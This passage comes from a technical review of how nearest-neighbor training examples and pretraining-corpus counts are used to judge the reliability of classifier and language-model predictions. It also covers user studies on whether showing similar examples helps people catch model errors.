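| Sentence pairs | 8.4 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Sentence pairs from another source | 9.8 | 3.9 | 1.8 |

On the sentence pairs from another source, the AUROC fell from 96.07 to 96.00. The excess AURC improved from 37.6 to 35.0, but this gain is about as large as the variation between runs. The neighbors help a lot when a user needs accurate probabilities, but less when the user only needs to rank predictions.

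Hashimoto and colleagues' speed tests raise doubts about how much the particular neighbors matter. When marking names in text, the model classifies every word, so an exact search doubled the running time. To speed it up, the researchers compressed the vectors, searched only part of the reference set and reduced the number of dimensions. The combined shortcuts found only 0.02% of the true nearest neighbors, yet the excess AURC was 20.12, compared with 20.14 for the exact search, and calibration got only slightly worse.

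The shortcuts may have found other examples at similar distances and with similar labels. Or W may have mostly acted as an ordinary temperature on this task. Temperature scaling without any neighbors had an excess AURC of 19.6, better than the method with neighbor labels. The version with distances alone beat temperature scaling, so neighbor distance still helped.

### Letting the neighbors answer when confidence is low

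Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, used neighbors to replace doubtful answers. They worked on natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their method works as follows:

1. It stores one last-layer vector for each fine-tuning example, rescaled so that every dimension has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
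2. For a new input, it finds the k nearest vectors and gives closer ones more weight.
3. It adds up the weights for each label, which gives the neighbors' own class probabilities.
4. If the model's softmax confidence is above a threshold, the method keeps the model's answer. Otherwise it uses the neighbors' most probable label.

Rajani and colleagues chose the thresholds on validation data. The table shows their results for two pretrained models, BERT and RoBERTa. ANLI consists of examples that people wrote to fool earlier models, and HANS tests whether a model relies on shortcuts such as shared words.

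| Test data | BERT threshold | BERT alone | BERT with neighbors | RoBERTa threshold | RoBERTa alone | RoBERTa with neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.74 | 75.7% | 75.8% | 0.55 | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| SNLI with edited examples | 0.53 | 70.5% | 71.0% | 0.40 | 76.8% | 77.3% |
| ANLI | 0.95 | 47.2% | 48.5% | 0.96 | 44.4% | 47.9% |
| HANS | 0.84 | 52.4% | 52.4% | 0.62 | 59.3% | 59.6% |

The largest gain, on ANLI, amounts to about 112 more correct answers out of 3,200. RoBERTa got most ANLI examples wrong, and with a threshold of 0.96, the neighbors decided the answer unless the model was almost certain. On HANS, the neighbors made BERT more accurate on hypotheses that do not follow from the premise, but its overall accuracy stayed the same, so it must have lost as many correct answers on hypotheses that do follow. These results show that neighbors can sometimes correct low-confidence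 answers, but they measure accuracy rather than how well a score ranks errors, so they give little evidence about the confident mistakes that a support score should catch.

A confident mistake can also have neighbors that agree with it. Rajani and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on edited examples in which "not" was much more common than before, and the model learned to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction. For this reason, it wrongly labelled one neutral example "contradiction". Three of the four nearest training examples were also labelled "contradiction", and all four contained "not". Conformity, the share of neighbors with the predicted label, would be 0.75 for this mistake.

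Disagreement with the nearest training example can also be misleading. Rajani and colleagues changed the labels of 10% of 1,666 training examples, then looked for validation inputs where BERT's prediction differed from the label of the nearest training example. They marked those training examples as possibly mislabelled. They were right about 84% of the marked examples, which included 73% of the changed labels. In this test, disagreement usually meant that the training label was wrong, and a support score would have given the model's prediction a lower reliability score because of that labelling error.

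### Counting names in the pretraining text

A language model answering freely generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time instead of choosing from a fixed set of classes. Each token has its own softmax probability, and the probability of the whole answer is their product, so five tokens at 0.95 each give 0.77. This product falls as answers get longer, and different wordings of the same answer, such as "NYC" and "New York City", split the probability between them. Token probability also measures how predictable the wording is, which may have little to do with whether the answer is correct.

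Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, replace the model's confidence with counts from its pretraining text. They worked mainly with OLMo-2, a family of language models whose corpus of about 4 trillion tokens is public. Their system decides when a model should look something up:

1. A small language model extracts the names in the question.
2. The system counts how often each name occurs in the corpus. If the average is below 1,000, it fetches Wikipedia passages before the model answers.
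3. After each sentence that the model writes, the small model extracts its claims as triples of a name, a relation and another name.
4. For each triple, the system counts the stretches of 1,000 tokens that contain both names.
5. If any count is zero, it searches for the first name and the relation, and the model rewrites the sentence.

In one example, the model had to name the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. It correctly named the director, Xawery Żuławski, but called his mother "Anna Żuławski". Because the two names never appeared together in the corpus, the system searched for his mother and found the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek.

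Min and colleagues compared this count-based system with systems that look things up when the model's own signals suggest doubt. With the smallest OLMo-2 model, the count-based system's answers exactly matched the reference on 32.7% of 1,000 questions that require combining several facts, compared with 22.9% for a system based on token probability, 22.8% for one based mainly on entropy and attention, and 20.1% with no lookup.

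That gap does not measure how well each signal detects errors, because the systems also searched for different things and the count-based system searched more often, 2.6 times per question against 1.0 for token probability. A version that used only the name counts in step 2 gives fairer evidence. It scored 27.6% with 0.76 lookups per question, while a system that always searched once for the same question scored 23.7%. The counts therefore helped identify the questions where a lookup was useful, but this comparison does not include the model's confidence.

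Min and colleagues also report accuracy by how common the names in the question are, so readers can judge how well the counts predict errors.

| Average occurrences of the names | Questions | Correct without lookup | Correct with entropy-based lookup | Correct with count-based lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 12.8% | 12.2% | 22.8% |
| 1–10 | 117 | 11.1% | 13.7% | 28.2% |
| 11–50 | 119 | 13.4% | 15.1% | 26.9% |
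| 51–100 | 66 | 27.3% | 36.4% | 34.8% |
| 101–500 | 198 | 23.2% | 23.7% | 32.8% |
| 501–1,000 | 71 | 29.6% | 35.2% | 39.4% |
| 1,001–5,000 | 141 | 24.1% | 31.9% | 41.8% |
| Over 5,000 | 108 | 25.9% | 29.6% | 42.6% |

Without lookup, accuracy roughly doubles once the names occur more than 50 times, then stays about the same. Ranking the 801 wrong and 199 correct answers by frequency group gives an AUROC of about 0.60, so name frequency alone is only a weak error detector. Min and colleagues do not report an AUROC for token probability on the same questions, so it is unclear which signal ranks the errors better or whether frequency adds information beyond confidence.

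For models with secret training data, Min and colleagues used the OLMo-2 corpus as a stand-in, assuming that large web collections overlap heavily. On the same questions, their system raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5-chat from 50.1% without lookup to 59.7%. They could not run the token-probability method on GPT-5-chat because of limits in OpenAI's interface. On the earlier GPT-4.1, that method scored 49.8%, compared with 64.6% for the counts.

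### Why matching text does not make an answer true

Two names can appear together in a corpus even when a claim linking them is false. For example, thousands of documents mention both Marie Curie and Paris, where she worked, but she was not born there. To measure how often this happens, Min and colleagues sampled 200 wrong answers from each of two question sets and used another language model to mark the false sentences. The co-occurrence check flagged 52% of the false sentences in the first set and 47% in the second. In 68% of the sentences it missed in the first set and 59% in the second, the names did occur together in the corpus but the stated relation was wrong.

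They then added a check for the whole claim as a phrase, including the relation between the two names. This caught 81% and 77% of the false sentences and raised accuracy by about two points, but it increased lookups by 39% to 51%. They do not report how many true sentences either check flagged, so these detection rates do not show how well the counts separate true sentences from false ones.

Even an exact match in the training data is weak evidence that a claim is true. A popular myth, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, appears word for word in many documents, including those that debunk it. A true claim may have no match because the corpus uses another name for the same person, or because the event happened after the text was collected.

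Tracing an answer to training documents has the same weakness. OLMoTrace, a tool for OLMo models, finds passages in the training data that match a model's output word for word. A reader can check whether these passages support the claim, which isn't possible with a count. But an automatic score based only on matches would be higher for the myth than for a true statement in new words. Influence estimates don't depend on matching words, but they require the correct answer, which is unknown. If the model's own answer is used instead, the estimates would largely repeat its token probabilities, as they repeat softmax confidence in classifiers.

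## Whether people catch more errors when shown similar training examples

A support score reduces an input's neighbors to one number, but a system can also show the neighbors to the person deciding whether to accept the prediction. A doctor might notice that an X-ray resembles the stored pneumonia cases only because they all show the same pacemaker. The distances alone would not reveal this. Several research groups have tested whether people use such examples well.

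In most of these experiments, participants see an input and the classifier's label and decide whether the label is right. The AUROC of their decisions is the average of the share of correct predictions they accept and the share of wrong predictions they reject. Someone who accepts 90% of correct predictions and rejects 40% of wrong ones has an AUROC of 0.65. Accepting everything or rejecting everything gives 0.5, so participants can't raise their score just by being more suspicious.

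### Nearest images compared with confidence alone

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) reports the most useful experiment for this question because one group saw only the model's label and its softmax confidence. The study recruited 320 people online. About half judged a ResNet-34's labels for ImageNet photographs, and the rest judged its labels for photographs of 120 dog breeds. The other four groups also saw the label and confidence. One of them was shown the three nearest training images of the predicted class as well, and the other three were shown a heatmap over the image instead of the training images.

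Before each question, every participant also read a definition of the predicted class and saw three typical training images of it. The experiment therefore tests whether images chosen for their similarity to the input help more than typical ones.

For each dataset, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen chose 50 correct and 50 wrong predictions at each of three confidence levels. Confidence therefore had an AUROC of about 0.5 on these images, much lower than in normal use. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

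| Predictions | ImageNet, confidence alone | ImageNet, with neighbors | Dogs, confidence alone | Dogs, with neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, confidence 0.8 or more | 92 | 97 | 87 | 97 |
| Correct, confidence 0.4 to 0.6 | 89 | 87 | 74 | 77 |
| Correct, confidence below 0.3 | 76 | 84 | 64 | 60 |
| Wrong, confidence below 0.3 | 79 | 89 | 67 | 56 |
| Wrong, confidence 0.4 to 0.6 | 59 | 55 | 33 | 25 |
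| Wrong, confidence 0.8 or more | 43 | 45 | 26 | 19 |
| All correct | 86 | 89 | 75 | 80 |
| All wrong | 61 | 63 | 42 | 33 |

On ImageNet, seeing the neighbors helped people judge both correct and wrong predictions slightly better, and the AUROC of their decisions rose from 0.73 to 0.76. On the dog images, people accepted more predictions, both correct and wrong. They caught 33% of the errors, compared with 42% for confidence alone, and the AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.56. Each figure for a single confidence level is based on only about 100 answers, so a gap of less than ten points could easily be chance.

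The gain in catching ImageNet errors came from predictions with a confidence below 0.3, where the low confidence was already a warning. A support score is most needed for confident errors. For those, the neighbors made almost no difference on ImageNet (43% against 45%) and seemed to do harm on the dog images (26% against 19%).

The neighbors look better when the results are weighted by how often each kind of prediction occurs in the full datasets. With this weighting, people shown neighbors made the right decision on 82.9% of the dog images. That beat every other group, and also the 81.1% achieved by simply accepting every prediction with a confidence of at least 0.5. About 71% of the dog images are correct predictions with high confidence, and people with neighbors accepted 97% of these instead of 87%, which alone adds nearly eight points to their overall accuracy. They did better because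 they trusted correct predictions more, even though they caught fewer errors.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen also included images that they had altered to fool the network. Showing people the neighbors raised their accuracy on the altered ImageNet images by about four points, but on the altered dog images, people shown only the confidence score did best. The nearest images of the predicted breed often looked almost identical to the dog's true breed, and most participants could not tell the two breeds apart.

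The heatmaps were no better overall. On the dog images, the group that rejected the most errors (46% of them) saw heatmaps that marked the most prominent object without using the classifier. This group also rejected more correct predictions than any other, so its members were probably more suspicious rather than better informed.

### Pointing out the matching parts

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) tested whether showing people which parts of two images match helps them compare the images. Their study, *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, had about 60 people per group on ImageNet and on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species.

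The researchers built three classifiers that label an image by comparing it with stored images. The plain version takes the most common label among the 20 nearest images and shows the user up to five neighbors with that label. The other two re-rank the 50 nearest images by comparing small regions, such as one bird's head with another's, then show five neighbors with the five best-matching regions marked. A fourth group of participants saw only the label and confidence of an ordinary ResNet-50.

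The table shows the percentage of right decisions. Two of the bird figures, 96 and 50, are calculated from the group's overall accuracy.

| What people saw | Birds, correct predictions | Birds, wrong predictions | Birds, all | ImageNet, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence | 90 | 41 | 65.5 | 81.6 |
| Plain neighbors | 96 | 33 | 64.8 | 75.8 |
| Matched regions, first method | 85 | 50 | 67.6 | 78.9 |
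| Matched regions, second method | 86 | 53 | 69.7 | 77.2 |

Plain neighbors made people accept more wrong bird labels, as they had with the dogs. With matched regions, people accepted fewer wrong labels and caught about half the errors, but they also rejected more correct predictions. In one example, both kinds of classifier mislabelled a bird as an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw plain neighbors accepted the label, and all three who saw matched regions rejected it.

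On ImageNet, the group shown only the label and confidence did best. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen warn that each group judged a different classifier's predictions on different images, so some groups may have had harder errors to catch. The displayed confidence also differed between classifiers. It was the softmax confidence for the ResNet-50 and the share of the 20 neighbors with the predicted label for the others.

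Two further groups allow a cleaner comparison because they saw the same neighbors as the matched-region groups, but without the marked regions. On birds, the marks raised accuracy by 3.5 points for one method and 4.0 for the other, both statistically significant gains. On ImageNet, the marks made no significant difference. This suggests that marks can help people on a hard task, but it doesn't show that neighbors help people who already see the model's confidence.

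Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen also estimated the accuracy of letting each classifier handle its most confident predictions and people handle the rest. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy by 2.5 points when people saw only the ResNet-50's label and confidence, by 2.1 and 2.5 points when they saw matched regions, and by 1.3 points when they saw plain neighbors. Leaving the unsure cases to people helped at least as much without examples as with them.

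### Neighbors from one class or several

Both experiments showed people neighbors only from the predicted class, which can make a wrong prediction look right. If a classifier labels an elegant tern as a Caspian tern, the person sees the Caspian terns that most resemble the photograph. The person can judge the label only by how similar the birds look, and the two species look very similar. The person does not see any elegant terns that are closer to the photograph, which the trust score would count against the prediction.

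Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, tested showing people training images from the classifier's other likely classes as well as the predicted one. For each bird, one group of 33 people saw five training images from the predicted class. Another group of 27 saw the nearest training image from each of the classifier's five most probable classes. Each person judged 30 predictions, and about half of all the predictions were wrong.

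| | Predicted class only | Five probable classes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted | 91% | 80% |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 22% | 49% |
| All decisions right | 55% | 65% |

People who saw the rival classes caught more than twice as many errors, but they also rejected twice as many correct predictions. The AUROC of their decisions was 0.65, compared with 0.57 for the other group, so they were both more suspicious and better at telling errors from correct predictions.

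The benefit depends on how common errors are. The classifier was right on 88.6% of the full test set, so 1,000 ordinary predictions would include about 114 errors. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, those who saw only the predicted class would catch 25 errors and reject 80 correct predictions. Those who saw five classes would catch 56 errors (31 more) but reject 179 correct predictions (99 more). The trade-off may be worthwhile for a cancer diagnosis but not for sorting holiday photographs. People might also become less suspicious if they saw fewer errors.

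In the experiment by Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, people who saw neighbors from the predicted class accepted about 67% of wrong bird labels, which is high. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues cite this result in support of their idea but overstate it as 81.5%, which is the share of all labels accepted, right and wrong.

Images from competing classes can help people correct a classifier's mistake only if the true class is among those shown. One of the bird classifiers had the true species among its ten most probable classes 98.6% of the time, but the display showed only five classes. The search for similar images also used the classifier's own features, so the images it found may reflect the same mistakes.

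### Neighbors that reveal the model's mistakes

Neighbors can also show a person where the model has failed before. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) studied 26 people, most with machine learning experience. Half judged from a census profile whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the rest guessed a person's profession from a short biography.

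Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with a model's prediction and an explanation. For half of the cases, the explanation was the two nearest training examples from any class, each with its true label and the model's prediction for it. For the other half, the explanation showed how much each feature, such as age or a particular word, contributed to the prediction. The model was wrong on 6 of the 16 cases.

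The table combines both tasks, using the counts that Chen and colleagues report.

| | With feature weights | With two neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers when the model was right | 114 of 130 | 114 of 130 |
| Right answers when the model was wrong | 16 of 78 | 34 of 78 |

People did much better with neighbors than with feature weights when the model was wrong, and no worse when it was right. But neighbors did not help people resist the model's errors better than having no model at all, because people judging alone had already been right in 38 of the 78 cases later shown with neighbors. Neighbors mostly avoided the harm that feature weights did. On the cases shown with feature weights, right answers fell from 31 of 78 to 16.

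The most useful warning was a pair of neighbors that the model had also got wrong. This warning appeared in 23 of the 78 cases where the model was wrong, and never when it was right. People gave the right answer in 20 of those 23 cases, compared with 14 of the other 55. A system could use this warning to compute a score without showing anyone the examples. However, the warning would rarely appear with a deep network that fits nearly all its training data, unless the neighbors came from held-out data.

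Chen and colleagues use this to explain why an earlier study by Wang and Yin found no such benefit from examples. Wang and Yin showed only examples the model had predicted correctly, so participants could never see this warning.

*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh et al., 2021) tested a nearest-neighbor display with 11 physicians and three medical students. The task was to classify single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram into four types. The neighbor display showed the 50 nearest training heartbeats from any class, with a bar chart of their labels and their signals drawn over one another. The comparison display showed the predicted class, its probability, and the parts of the signal that mattered most to the prediction.

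When participants used the neighbors, they agreed with 48% of the wrong predictions and 70% of the correct ones. When they used the comparison display, they agreed with wrong predictions more often (73%) than with correct ones (64%). Suresh and colleagues saw some of them change their first assessment and look for features that justified the model's mistake.

The experiment was small, with 56 judgments of wrong predictions per display, and "not sure" counted as not agreeing. The displays also showed predictions from different methods, since the neighbor display used the most common label among the neighbors instead of the network's answer. The neighbors did lead participants to question the data. Some very similar heartbeats had different labels, probably because the original annotators had also seen the beats before and after.

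### Whether people look at the examples

All these displays depend on people studying the examples. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants in a user study did not read every AI explanation in detail, contrary to the researchers' assumption. The study covers AI explanations in general, but a busy radiologist could just as easily skip a row of similar X-rays.

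*Comparables XAI* (2026) describes examples as a naturally simple form of explanation that people easily understand. Eleven of Chen and colleagues' participants preferred the feature weights, ten preferred the examples and five had no preference. Seven of the eleven who preferred feature weights did better with examples, so asking people which display they like is a poor way to choose one. The participants had to think aloud, which probably made them pay more attention than they would at work.

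### What a missing confidence-only group hides

An experiment can overstate the benefit of showing neighbors if no group sees confidence without them. In a hypothetical experiment, four groups each judge the same 100 wrong predictions. The group that sees only the label rejects 20, the group that sees the label and neighbors rejects 45, the group that sees the label and confidence rejects 40, and the group that sees all three rejects 46. Neighbors therefore help people catch 25 more errors if the system would otherwise show only the label, but only 6 more if it already displays confidence.

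The overlap arises because neighbors and confidence often cast doubt on the same predictions. If 30 of 50 neighboring heartbeats have the predicted label, the bar chart gives a physician much the same information as a probability of 0.6. But the overlap could be small, and if the neighbors exposed different errors, the group that saw everything might reject 60. Only an experiment that includes the last two groups can show how large the overlap is.

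The table compares the experiments by the AUROC of people's decisions, calculated from the published rates. For Chen and colleagues, a rejection counts only if the person also gave the right answer.

| Experiment | First group saw | Second group saw | AUROC, first group | AUROC, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, ImageNet | Confidence | Confidence and neighbors from the predicted class | 0.73 | 0.76 |
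| Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, dogs | Confidence | Confidence and neighbors from the predicted class | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, birds | Confidence | Confidence and neighbors from the predicted class | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, birds | Images from the predicted class | Images from five classes | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Chen and colleagues, both tasks | Feature weights | Two neighbors from any class | 0.54 | 0.66 |
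| Suresh and colleagues, heartbeats | Class probability and highlights | 50 neighbors from any class | 0.46 | 0.61 |

When the comparison group saw only confidence scores, showing neighbors changed the AUROC by at most 0.03 in either direction. The other experiments show gains of 0.08 to 0.15, but their comparison groups saw displays that can mislead people, such as images from the predicted class only. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) similarly reports that individual explanations did not significantly improve performance compared with showing confidence scores. It also reports that rule-based and example-based explanations often made people rely more on AI predictions, even wrong ones.

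The larger gains may still be partly real, because the same three experiments also showed people neighbors from other classes. The experiments in the first three rows used neighbors from the predicted class, which are the most likely to make a wrong answer look right. The two differences always occur together in the table, so we can't tell from it which one matters more. Separating them would require two groups judging the same predictions, one seeing confidence alone and the other seeing confidence and images from rival classes.
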